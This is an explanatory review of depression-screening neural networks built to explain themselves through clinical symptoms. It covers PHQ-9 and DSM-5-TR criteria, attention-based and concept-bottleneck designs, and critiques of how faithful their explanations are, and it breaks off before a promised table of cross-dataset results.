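# Mental-health models designed to explain themselves through clinical symptoms

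## Symptom criteria, attention and faithful explanation

Mental-health screening models use a person's writing or speech to estimate whether they have a disorder, or how severe it is. Many are neural networks, and a probability alone gives a clinician nothing to check. Some researchers therefore build the explanation into the network and tie it to the symptoms clinicians already use. The network may weigh passages of text separately for each symptom, score the symptoms before it scores the disorder, or pass evidence along a graph of clinical concepts. Most of this work concerns depression, so this section starts with the criteria for depression.

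### Nine symptoms and the scores built on them

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the standard symptom lists and diagnostic rules in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose 2022 text revision goes by the name DSM-5-TR. For a major depressive episode, UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints nine symptoms, here in shortened form:

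1. depressed mood
2. markedly less interest or pleasure in activities
3. a significant change in weight or appetite
4. insomnia or hypersomnia (sleeping too much)
5. agitation or slowing of movement that other people can observe
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death, or suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts

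A diagnosis requires at least five of these symptoms within the same two weeks, as a change from how the person functioned before, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Most of the symptoms must be present nearly every day. They must also cause clinically significant distress or impairment, and must not result from a substance or another medical condition. The clinician checks that a psychotic disorder does not explain the episode better and that the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode. After a bereavement or another serious loss, the clinician has to judge whether a depressive episode is present in addition to ordinary grief.

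The rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people can both meet it with only one symptom in common. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* also notes the variety of symptoms behind a single diagnostic label. This variety is a practical reason for a model to report symptoms as well as a verdict.

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) has one item for each of the nine symptoms. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total of 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians can remember those numbers easily. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on thoughts of death and self-harm. *Equivalency of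 the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* explains that researchers increasingly use this shorter form because most people who endorse the ninth item are not suicidal. The PHQ-8 has a maximum score of 24, but the usual cut-off is still 10. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) examined that cut-off in a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States.

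Someone can score 10 without meeting the DSM rule. For example, scores of 3 for sleep, 3 for fatigue, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration add up to 10, but that is only four symptoms, and they include neither low mood nor loss of interest, one of which the rule requires. Kroenke and colleagues gave the PHQ-9 a separate diagnostic algorithm that counts symptoms instead of adding points. It requires five symptoms on "more than half the days", including one of those two, and counts the self-harm item at any frequency. This algorithm is still looser than the DSM wording. When they relaxed the threshold from "nearly every day" to "more than half the days", the share of major depression that the algorithm caught rose from 37% to 73%, with specificity still at 94%. A clinician must still rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania.

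The same study included telephone interviews with 580 primary care patients, in which a mental health professional made diagnoses without seeing the questionnaire scores. A cutoff of 10 or more flagged 88% of patients with major depression (its sensitivity) and cleared 88% of those without it (its specificity). Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36 had major depression at interview; another 34 had a depressive disorder with fewer symptoms, and 33 had no depressive disorder. Because major depression was rare in the sample (41 of 580), a modest error rate among the other patients produced more false positives than true positives.

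Later work on pooled data supports this. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, gathered data on 44,503 participants from 100 studies. In the studies that used semistructured interviews, the kind closest to a clinical assessment, sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off were both 0.85. Against fully structured interviews, which need no clinical judgement, sensitivity fell to 0.64, so the questionnaire's measured accuracy depends a good deal on the type of interview it is compared with. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, found that prevalence was 24.6% when based on a score of 10 or more, but 12.1% when based on diagnostic interviews. Because depression questionnaires, as they write, "are not for diagnostic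 classification", a positive screen is a reason to assess someone further.

### What the training labels measure

This matters for screening models because much of their training data contains no clinician's diagnosis. In their review, *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media*, Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2026) found that over 80% of studies used Reddit or X. Researchers often label such data by searching for users who say they have been diagnosed. The review's example post for depression includes the words "I'm diagnosed with depression". This kind of label shows only that someone publicly claimed a diagnosis. The claim may be false, the person may have been well when writing their other posts, and the comparison group may include people with depression who never mentioned it.

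E-DAIC, the Extended Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, is the other data set that recurs. It holds 275 recorded interviews between participants and an animated virtual interviewer, each labeled with the participant's PHQ-8 score. The score measures how often participants said that symptoms had bothered them over two weeks. A model that predicted it perfectly would therefore reproduce the questionnaire's results, including its false alarms.

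### Attention as a weighted average

Many of the designs rely on attention, a component that lets a network draw more heavily on some parts of its input than on others. The network first represents each word as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Attention then combines the vectors into one:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j)}$$

In this formula, $v_i$ is the value vector of word $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. The score $s_i$ measures how well the word's key, a second vector, matches a query vector that represents the kind of information to look for. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

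If the words in "I barely slept" have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials of those scores are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the values were single numbers, say 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the output would be 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.9, or about 0.71, most of it from "slept". In a real network the values are long vectors, and training determines the scores.

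*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) places attention in a family of designs that extend linear regression by letting each feature's coefficient change from one input to the next. An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a word contributed to the prediction, even though it resembles a regression coefficient. In the small example, if the value of "slept" had been 0, the word would have kept its weight of 0.67 but added nothing to the sum. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

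In self-attention the queries and keys come from the same text, while in cross-attention they come from different sources. A designer can, for instance, derive the query from the PHQ-9 item on sleep and the keys and values from the turns of an interview transcript. The network then computes one set of weights over the transcript for sleep, another for appetite, and so on through the questionnaire. Each item gets its own summary of the interview and a list of the passages that weighed most in that summary.

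### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

An intrinsically interpretable model is one whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. A small decision tree is a standard example, since the path from root to leaf determines the prediction and also explains it. Ji and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks that produce a prediction and an explanation together and can still be trained end to end. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Three such methods are often compared with symptom-based designs as alternatives.

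LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and presents each word's coefficient as its importance.

SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the average change in the model's output from adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and a baseline output. With many features, SHAP has to approximate the values.

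Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline input, such as a blank text, and moves in small steps towards the real input, measuring at each step how sensitive the output is to each feature. It then multiplies each feature's average sensitivity by that feature's total change from the baseline, so the results again add up to the change in output.

All three methods explain individual predictions. LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. Ji and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods in general often require heavy computation and struggle to capture how the trained model processes its input. They add that built-in explanations can also be unreliable, because even when a network has a dedicated structure for each feature's contribution, the numbers in it may reflect spurious correlations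 or tangled interactions between features. They propose constraining those numbers during design and training.

These complaints concern faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. For example, a classifier trained on Reddit users with self-reported diagnoses might be given the post "Diagnosed last year. I can't sleep and I hate myself." It returns a 93% probability of depression and highlights "can't sleep" and "hate myself" as its explanation. A psychiatrist would find that persuasive, because the phrases match two of the nine symptoms. But if deleting both phrases only lowered the probability to 91%, while deleting "diagnosed" instead lowered it to 20%, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because the model relied mainly on the word used to label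 its training data.

This confusion is especially likely with symptom-based designs. If a model's explanations can use only PHQ-9 terms, they will look clinical regardless of what the network computed. A clinician's approval is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, though it may be useful for other purposes.

### The case for models understandable by design

A 2023 framework called TIFU (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability) explains why psychiatry should nevertheless want models of this kind. It began with a survey of 25 papers on explainable AI in mental health, 15 of them original research. The survey found no settled meaning for "explainable". Studies of brain images almost always treated a model as explainable because the researchers had applied a method such as LIME or SHAP to it. TIFU focuses instead on whether people can understand a model,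 and divides that question into two parts.

The model computes $y=g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns the raw input into features and $g$ turns the features into a prediction. The model is transparent if its inputs and features match how people understand the same things, or if the relations among them have a clinical meaning. It is interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions: a person can state how $g$ transforms its inputs, the parameters of $g$ have a clinical meaning, or the presentation lets a user explore how the output responds to the input. Logistic regression on a list of symptoms is transparent and meets all three conditions for interpretability. If the coefficient for insomnia were 0.7, insomnia would roughly double the odds of the diagnosis, and a clinician could see this from the model itself.

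The argument for psychiatry in particular starts from its loose categories. Symptoms, disorders and their suspected causes are related only probabilistically, and diagnoses do not correspond one to one with biology. Clinicians reason from symptoms to the disorder that best explains them. Given symptoms $S$, they look for the disorder $D$ with the highest $\Pr(D\mid S)\propto\Pr(S\mid D)\Pr(D)$. A tool meant to help them should present its evidence in a form that fits this inference, and symptoms fit far better than pixels or fragments of words.

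TIFU permits opaque networks. Where the input is too complex for anything simpler, its proposers recommend that developers use the network only for preprocessing and pass its outputs to an interpretable model, which makes the decision. Symptom bottlenecks, which force all information through a layer of symptom scores, work in much the same way. If a simple second stage cannot do the job, TIFU's proposers argue, the model remains opaque, may well overfit, and is unlikely to be useful where the stakes are high.

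This is an argument from principle, with a tutorial on simulated data. The definition does not require testing whether an explanation is faithful. Any one of the three conditions is enough for interpretability, so an interactive display on top of an opaque $g$ could qualify even if the model bases its predictions on something other than the symptoms it displays. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations built from clinical symptoms reflect what a model used more accurately than those produced afterwards by LIME, SHAP or gradients.

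## Attention guided by questionnaire items

Cross-attention can give each questionnaire item its own list of relevant passages, provided that each item's attention weight is divided among the passages. Some published designs use a questionnaire only to choose the network's input, while others place its questions inside the attention layer or train the network on the answers. This choice affects what readers can infer about a symptom from a high weight.

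### Choosing posts with a depression scale

*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a questionnaire to filter Reddit users' posts. Users often have hundreds or thousands of posts, and running a large network on all of them takes a lot of time and computation. Zhang and colleagues wrote one short template, such as "I always cry", for each of the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), another common depression questionnaire. They added three templates that mention depression directly: "I feel depressed", "I am diagnosed with depression" and "I am treating my depression".

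A pretrained encoder turns every post and template into a vector. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, measures how close a post is to a template. The network receives the 16 posts closest to any template. Each post keeps the name of its nearest template as its "diagnostic basis".

BERT, a pretrained language model, then encodes the posts, and further layers add context from the user's other selected posts. An attention layer combines the resulting vectors $p'_k$ with these weights:

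$$\alpha_k=\frac{\exp(Wp'_k+b)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{16}\exp(Wp'_{k'}+b)}$$

The denominator sums over posts, so the weights rank posts. Each user has only one set of weights, and a separate similarity step supplies the symptom names. In the published example, a post about a first course of antidepressants has a weight of 0.202, about three times the 0.0625 that equal weighting would give. A post about crying at the end of a film has a weight of 0.021, and the similarity step wrongly ranks "Sadness" as its nearest template. A post's weight and its similarity scores don't depend on each other, so a heavily weighted post can receive the wrong symptom name.

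Filtering improved accuracy. On eRisk2017, a set of 892 Reddit users, the model reached an F1 of 70.3 in the best of three runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged users who have the depression label) with recall (the share of labeled users the model flags). The same network reached 62.5 with posts chosen by clustering and 43.2 with each user's latest posts.

It is less clear that the symptoms were responsible, because searching for posts that resemble three general statements about depression worked about as well as searching by symptom. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on two larger Reddit data sets. The 21 BDI-II symptom templates scored 78.9 on one set and 60.1 on the other, while the three direct templates scored 77.1 and 65.4.

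Later systems retrieve smaller pieces of evidence. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026), for instance, builds a set of short symptom-bearing passages for each user and each BDI-II item. This makes it easier to see which text a symptom score is meant to be based on.

### Nine questions inside the network

PSAT, short for "process knowledge-infused cross-attention", moves the questionnaire into the network itself. Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines*, object that LIME and SHAP play no part in a model's reasoning. They built PSAT on BERT and used the PHQ-9 as its clinical guideline. It works in five steps:

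1. An ontology, here a structured vocabulary, links everyday and clinical phrases to the nine PHQ-9 questions. Its entries have the form "Q1, loss of pleasure, 404684003", where the number identifies the concept in SNOMED-CT, a standard clinical terminology. Dalal and colleagues started from an existing lexicon and extracted about 18,000 key phrases from all the posts in three of their data sets. They kept the 4,700 that SNOMED-CT contains, and aligned phrases with questions at a cosine similarity of at least 0.80.
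2. A tagger marks these phrases in the post, so that "can't leave the bed" can stay together as a unit of meaning.
3. The network embeds the tagged post and passes it through one self-attention layer and a normalization step.
4. Nine cross-attention blocks, one per question, combine the post with the questionnaire. According to the written description, the queries come from the post, while the keys and values come from the questions.
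5. The network joins the nine outputs into one long vector, and an ordinary feed-forward classifier turns it into a prediction.

A separate visualizer compares the words that receive attention with the ontology and keeps concepts with a similarity above 0.80. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, then writes an explanation from those concepts, so the text a clinician reads is two steps removed from the attention weights. In one example, "poor eating habits" in a post becomes "poor appetite" in the explanation. The new wording fits the PHQ-9 item better, but people can eat badly without losing their appetite.

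### Which words compete for weight

The usual attention formula settles what those weights can rank. Suppose a post has $m$ words and question $k$ has $\ell_k$ words. With queries $q_i$ from the post and keys $k_j$ from the question, the weight that links post word $i$ to question word $j$ is

$$A^{(k)}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j'=1}^{\ell_k}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The denominator runs over the words of the question, so every post word distributes a total weight of exactly 1 among them. Suppose the question is shortened to "trouble sleeping". The post word "insomnia" might give 0.1 to "trouble" and 0.9 to "sleeping", while "university" gives 0.5 to each. Both post words have a total of 1. The weights show which part of the question each word matches best, but they cannot rank "insomnia" above "university" as evidence.

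The attention weights cannot show which question contributed most to the prediction either, although Dalal and colleagues suggest inspecting the nine matrices for this purpose. Every matrix has $m$ rows that each add up to 1, so all nine questions receive the same total weight. A difference between questions would have to come from the value vectors and the classifier, which a heat map of the weights does not show.

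In a more extreme case, the network would represent each question by a single vector. The softmax would then have only one element to normalize, so every weight would equal 1 and the block's output would be the same for every word of every post.

The published pseudocode describes a different network, in which the keys and values come from the tagged post after it passes through a separate embedding layer for each of the nine blocks. (The formula also places the values inside the softmax, probably by misprint.) In this version the softmax is taken across the words of the post, so the weights can rank them. But the text of the PHQ-9 questions no longer enters the attention calculation. The sleep and appetite blocks differ instead in their embedding layers, which can change during training.

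Training does little to keep the blocks separate. When the only label is depressed or not depressed, nothing rewards the third block for attending to sleep. One of the data sets, PRIMATE, has a yes/no label for each PHQ-9 question, but the classifier predicts all nine answers from the joined vector, so it can use the appetite block to answer the question about sleep.

### PSAT's results and its measure of explanation

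Dalal and colleagues tested PSAT on four Reddit datasets. PRIMATE has 2,003 posts from a depression help forum. CLEF e-Risk covers 828 users, 79 of them with self-reported depression. CAMS has 5,051 posts labeled with apparent causes of distress, such as work or relationships. R-CSSRS covers 500 users labeled for suicide risk. It is the only dataset that goes beyond depression, and PSAT used five blocks based on a suicide-risk scale for it. The twelve baselines included BERT, versions of BERT trained on mental health text, and the larger MentaLLAMA.

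| Data set | Accuracy measure | PSAT | Best baseline | PSAT's AKC | Best baseline AKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF e-Risk | F1 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| PRIMATE | F1 | 61.6 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| CAMS | mean F1 over six causes | 83.0 | 78.5 | 50.4 | 23.7 |
| R-CSSRS | accuracy | 72.1 | 73.3 | 32.4 | 29.0 |

PSAT's clearest gain in accuracy is on PRIMATE, whose labels are the PHQ-9 questions. Its CAMS average includes a perfect F1 of 1.0 for "bias or abuse", which is surprising because the annotators' agreement on the causes was only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Every baseline differs from PSAT in architecture or training text as well as in the use of the questionnaire. Testing the same network with unrelated questions in place of the PHQ-9 would have isolated the questionnaire's effect, but Dalal and colleagues did not do this.

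AKC stands for Average Knowledge Capture, a measure they devised to score explanations. They describe it as the cosine similarity between the words a model highlights and the concepts in the PHQ-9 ontology, averaged over posts and concepts. In simpler notation, the printed formula is

$$\text{AKC}=\frac{1}{P\,C}\sum_{\text{posts}}\sum_{w}\sum_{c}s_{wc}\log s_{wc}$$

where $P$ is the number of posts, $C$ is the number of concepts, and $s_{wc}$ is the cosine similarity between highlighted word $w$ and concept $c$. This cannot be what they computed. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the sum can never be positive, yet all the reported scores are. Reversing the sign would not help, because a perfect match would then score 0 and the highest score would go to a mediocre similarity of about 0.37.

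Even as described in words, AKC measures only whether the highlighted words resemble the ontology's vocabulary. This gives PSAT an advantage, because it matches posts to that same ontology before making a prediction. More importantly, AKC doesn't measure how removing a highlighted word affects the prediction. A model that relied on the word "diagnosed" while highlighting "can't sleep" could therefore get an excellent score.

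Five faculty psychologists wrote explanations for 15 posts, with an average AKC of 0.346, compared with 0.350 for PSAT's explanations. These scores support the conclusion that both sets contain about the same amount of PHQ-9 vocabulary. They don't support Dalal and colleagues' broader conclusion that the content of PSAT's explanations is at least as good as that of human ones. AKC can help show that an explanation uses clinical terms, which bears on its plausibility, but it provides no evidence of faithfulness.

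### Matching questions to segments of speech

Nerella and Yarra (2026), in *Clinically Inspired Symptom-Guided Depression Detection from Emotion-Aware Speech Representations*, reverse the roles. Their queries come from the questionnaire, and their keys and values come from the participant's speech. A language model, RoBERTa-large, converts each of the eight PHQ-8 questions into a vector that serves as the initial query. A speech model called PDEM, trained to recognize how aroused, positive and dominant a speaker sounds, converts each segment of the recording into 1,024 numbers. For symptom $s$ and segment $i$, the attention weight is

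$$\alpha_{si}=\frac{\exp\left(q_s\cdot k_i/(\tau_s\sqrt{d_k})\right)}{\sum_{i'=1}^{N}\exp\left(q_s\cdot k_{i'}/(\tau_s\sqrt{d_k})\right)}$$

The denominator now runs over the $N$ segments of the interview. For each symptom, the segments' weights sum to 1, so a high weight can point to a particular moment as possible evidence for that symptom, which PSAT's written description does not allow.

The network learns a separate temperature $\tau_s$ for each symptom, and a lower temperature concentrates the weights on fewer segments. If three segments have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the top segment gets a weight of 0.51 at a temperature of 2, 0.67 at 1 and 0.87 at 0.5. Nerella and Yarra reasoned that sleep problems might show across many segments, while slowed movement or agitation might show clearly in a single one.

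A separate small network then maps each symptom's weighted average to a score $\hat y_s$ between 0 and 3, and the total is $\hat Y=\sum_{s=1}^{8}\hat y_s$. Training minimizes the squared error on all eight item scores. This design connects each query to its symptom far more firmly than PSAT does, although the queries can still drift from the wording of the questions during training.

On the 56 test interviews of E-DAIC, the model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.13 points on the 24-point scale and a root mean square error (RMSE), which penalizes large errors more heavily, of 5.15. Its concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.52. This coefficient equals 1 when predictions and true scores agree perfectly:

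$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2\,\text{cov}(\hat Y,Y)}{\sigma^2_{\hat Y}+\sigma^2_Y+(\mu_{\hat Y}-\mu_Y)^2}$$

A previous model based on the same speech features had an RMSE of 5.58 and a CCC of 0.48. Nerella and Yarra present their results as the best on E-DAIC, but that holds only for the systems they compared. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, which includes earlier systems with a CCC of up to 0.68, most of which also used transcripts. SIGMA's own model has a CCC of 0.762.

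The evidence for the learned temperatures is mixed:

| Temperature | RMSE | MAE | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.36 | 4.22 | 0.55 |
| one for all symptoms | 5.31 | 4.17 | 0.54 |
| one per symptom | 5.15 | 4.13 | 0.52 |

Errors and agreement both fell, which can happen when predictions move closer to the average. This avoids large errors but makes severe and mild cases harder to tell apart. The differences are also small for a test with 56 people. When Tang and colleagues retrained their own text-based models from five random starting points, CCC typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04.

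Among the individual symptoms, depressed mood and psychomotor change had the lowest errors, with MAEs of 0.57 and 0.59. Sleep (0.90) and tiredness (0.84) had the highest. Nerella and Yarra take this to mean that mood and psychomotor change can be detected reliably from speech, but internal states such as fatigue cannot. (For the two best symptoms, their text gives RMSEs of 0.280 and 0.375, while their table gives 0.728 and 0.738. The table must be right, since RMSE cannot be smaller than MAE.)

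The distribution of answers offers a simpler explanation. In E-DAIC, 74.5% of participants scored 0 for psychomotor change, compared with 30.5% for tiredness. A model that always guessed 0 for psychomotor change would be right about three times out of four. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their model and concluded that accuracy depended on how concentrated the answers were, rather than on how directly people talk about a symptom.

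They also raise a broader concern about speech models. Their audio-only model, which used the standard acoustic features supplied with E-DAIC, had a CCC of 0.002, while a formula using only the number of utterances reached 0.141. PDEM's features are richer, and interview length alone is unlikely to explain a CCC of 0.52. But Nerella and Yarra report no length-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of their result comes from emotion in the voice.

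Their main evidence for interpretability is a heat map for one participant. Two segments stand out, and their transcripts contain phrases such as "can't sleep at night" and "feeling depressed all the time". This is encouraging, but both segments mention several symptoms at once, so they are weak evidence that the sleep query responds to sleep in particular. The network also received acoustic features, not a transcript, so it may have responded to the tone of those segments rather than the words a reader notices.

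### One set of weights for nine symptoms

A model can also predict symptoms without giving each one its own attention. Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Depression Detection on Social Media Using Multi-Task Learning with BERT*, developed such a model for Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. One attention layer weighs the characters within each post, and another weighs the user's posts. The network adds data on posting times, interactions and topics, and compresses everything into a single vector. From that vector it predicts depression, nine DSM-5 symptoms and a severity level, with this training loss:

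$$L=L_{\text{depression}}+0.3\,L_{\text{symptoms}}+0.2\,L_{\text{severity}}$$

The softmaxes run over characters and posts, so the weights can rank both, but all nine symptom predictions share the same weights. In Jin and Zhang's example, the post "Another sleepless night, can't fall asleep" has a weight of 0.35. This is the post's share of the user's overall text summary, and the network has no separate weight for the post's relevance to sleep. Jin and Zhang write that attention can learn different patterns for different symptoms, but the weights cannot show these patterns separately because all the symptoms share one summary. The heat map also leaves out the behavioral and topic data, which raised F1 from 89.2 to 91.8.

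The symptom labels came from keyword rules. The rule for sleep disturbance, for example, required expressions such as "insomnia" to appear more than three times in a user's 30 most recent posts. Two psychology graduate students checked the labels of 100 users and found 82.3% of the labels correct. The model's average F1 of 84.8 on symptoms therefore measures mainly how well it reproduces the rules. When its character weights highlight "insomnia", the model may have learned only the keyword that generated the label.

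For depression itself, Jin and Zhang report an F1 of 91.8, against 90.5 for the strongest baseline. Replacing the two-level attention with a single level lowered F1 by 1.4 points, and removing the symptom and severity tasks lowered it by 2.2. These ablations suggest that both components help, but the margin over the baseline is uncertain because the precision and recall in the main results table, 89.7 and 92.4, give an F1 of 91.0 rather than the reported 91.8.

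There are larger doubts about the data. Jin and Zhang used WU3D, a public set of 32,570 Weibo users, and state that 1,390 had depression confirmed through clinical interviews and the PHQ-9. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who created the set, give the same total in *A Multitask Deep Learning Approach for User Depression Detection on Sina Weibo* but count 10,325 depressed users. Their labelers judged people's posts, looking for self-reported diagnoses, accounts of antidepressant use, repeated descriptions of suffering, or suicidal intent. *LMILAtt* (2025), a later study of the same data, counts 9,865, much closer to the original figure.

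Jin and Zhang's error analysis doesn't fit their count either. They report 30 missed users as 6.0% of the depressed group, which implies 500 depressed users in the test, but a tenth of 1,390 is 139. If the original account of WU3D is correct, a heat map that highlights "suicide" may partly reproduce the labelers' criteria, and the results provide little evidence about clinical diagnoses.

### What connects a weight to a symptom

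These designs align attention with symptoms to three degrees. In the weakest case, a network learns general attention weights, and a researcher later recognizes symptoms in the passages with the highest weights. Zhang and colleagues' post weights are of this kind. Symptom labels helped train Jin and Zhang's weights, but a researcher still has to recognize any individual symptom afterward.

A closer alignment uses questionnaire items as queries or keys, as in PSAT. This gives every symptom a place in the network, but labeling a component does not determine what it learns. For example, *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026), a model for counseling transcripts, has eight learned queries, one for each PHQ-8 item, and adds eight item scores to get a total. On DAIC-WOZ, the 189-interview predecessor of E-DAIC, the best setting gave the individual item scores no weight in training, so training depended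 only on the total. The names of the queries are arbitrary in that setting, because swapping the "sleep" and "appetite" queries, along with everything that depends on them, would leave the total unchanged.

The closest alignment comes from training each item's attention on that item's score, as Nerella and Yarra do. Swapping sleep and appetite would then increase the error. But the label gives only the correct sleep score, not the location of the evidence in the interview. Because PHQ-8 symptoms tend to occur together, a passage about low mood can help predict poor sleep. A sleep query could therefore attend to that passage and produce an accurate score without attending to what the participant said about sleeping.

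This can't be seen in accuracy tables, which only measure whether the final scores were right. The tables also don't always show that the attention mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced EmoTrack's eight queries with a plain average, the error on DAIC-WOZ rose by 8.8%, or about 0.22 points, but the full model's error varied by 0.39 points between random initializations. In SIGMA, the trained weights of the cross-attention between text, audio and video had become uniform, and Tang and colleagues found no meaningful loss when they replaced it.

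Example heat maps are also weak evidence because researchers choose which ones to print, and interviews with depressed people contain many phrases that look like symptoms. Expert-annotated corpora allow researchers to check the highlighted passages across many cases, but even perfect agreement with the experts would not show whether the model's output depended on those passages. For Nerella and Yarra's participant, a direct test would be to remove the two highlighted segments, run the model again and see whether the sleep score changes more than when two other segments of similar length are removed.

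## Predictions that pass through symptom scores

Nerella and Yarra's speech model has a symptom bottleneck, which means the recording can affect the predicted total only through the eight symptom scores. Readers therefore know which numbers the final step used, whereas with attention weights they would have to guess. They still need to check whether the score labeled "sleep" is closely related to sleep.

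### Correcting a score and rerunning the output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the general design as two functions:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Here $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores for a fixed list of concepts, and $f$ turns those scores into the prediction $\hat y$. In the medical example, the network scored ten features that radiologists look for in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and predicted the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. In a depression model, the concepts could be the PHQ-8 items, and $f$ could add up their scores.

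A user who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and run $f$ again. Suppose a model reads an interview and gives the eight items scores of 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The total is 10, which is a positive screen. A clinician sees that the 2 for sleep is based on a remark about the participant's husband, who has insomnia, and changes it to 0. The total falls to 8, and the screen becomes negative. The correction changes only the model's score and does not show what would happen if the participant's sleep changed.

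This doesn't work in a model like Jin and Zhang's, which predicts depression and the nine symptoms separately from one shared vector, so overwriting the sleep prediction doesn't change the depression prediction. It also works poorly if the model has a direct path from input to output that bypasses the symptom scores, because that path may carry its own information about sleep.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions:

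- Independent training fits $g$ to the true concept values and, separately, fits $f$ to those same true values.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing the error in $\hat y$ plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error on a severity scale from 0 to 3 was 0.42 with joint or sequential training, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted features with the radiologists' readings, the error fell to about 0.3. These readings came from stored annotations, so the experiment shows how much accurate corrections would help but doesn't test how well doctors would choose them.

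Joint training can go wrong when $\lambda$ is too small. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, concept errors had little effect on training, and replacing the model's symptom scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. The layer's ten values still had clinical names, but $f$ was not using them as measures of those symptoms.

### Nine frozen symptom classifiers

In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) built an early bottleneck model for depression and tested it on Reddit. They had no large set of posts with symptom labels, so they made one. For each PHQ-9 question, they wrote text patterns such as "can't sleep" and searched for them in posts from 127 mental health forums and in a second collection that excludes such forums. They discarded matches that were negated or hypothetical, and matches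 in posts that were cheerful or about other people. The negative examples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, posts about other symptoms, and altered copies in which "I" became "she".

Nguyen and colleagues trained nine small convolutional networks, each to detect one symptom from BERT's representation of a post. A convolutional network slides a window along a sequence to pick up local patterns. They then froze all nine and trained another convolutional network to predict whether a user was depressed from the nine outputs for the user's first 400 posts, in chronological order. Because the symptom classifiers were frozen, the depression labels could not change what they had learned.

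They varied how much could pass through the symptom layer:

- The "scores" version passes on nine numbers per post, one for each symptom.
- The "vectors" version passes on the last hidden layer of each classifier, so each symptom contributes a long list of numbers.
- PHQ9Plus passes on the nine scores and a tenth that belongs to no symptom and learns from the depression labels.
- The unconstrained version has no symptom layer, and the final network reads BERT's output directly.

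The strictest version counted how often the text patterns appeared in a user's posts and compared the count with a threshold, without using any symptom classifiers.

Annotators labeled 900 samples by hand to check the classifiers. F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating, with sleep at 0.64. Many errors came from symptom-like phrases with a narrower meaning, such as "I completely lost my interest in him". But the classifiers had learned more than the exact patterns. When Nguyen and colleagues trained them on one group of patterns and tested them on posts that matched only the other group, F1 was between 0.66 and 0.86.

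### Moving between Reddit data sets

Nguyen and colleagues used three data sets that define depression differently. RSDD has about 9,000 users who reported a diagnosis, along with about 107,000 controls, and leaves out posts in mental health forums. eRisk2018 also relies on self-reports but keeps those posts, and has 214 depressed users and 1,493 controls. TRT's 6,805 depressed users are members of a depression forum, and its 57,155 controls come from AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. The table gives F1 for every pairing of training and test data.

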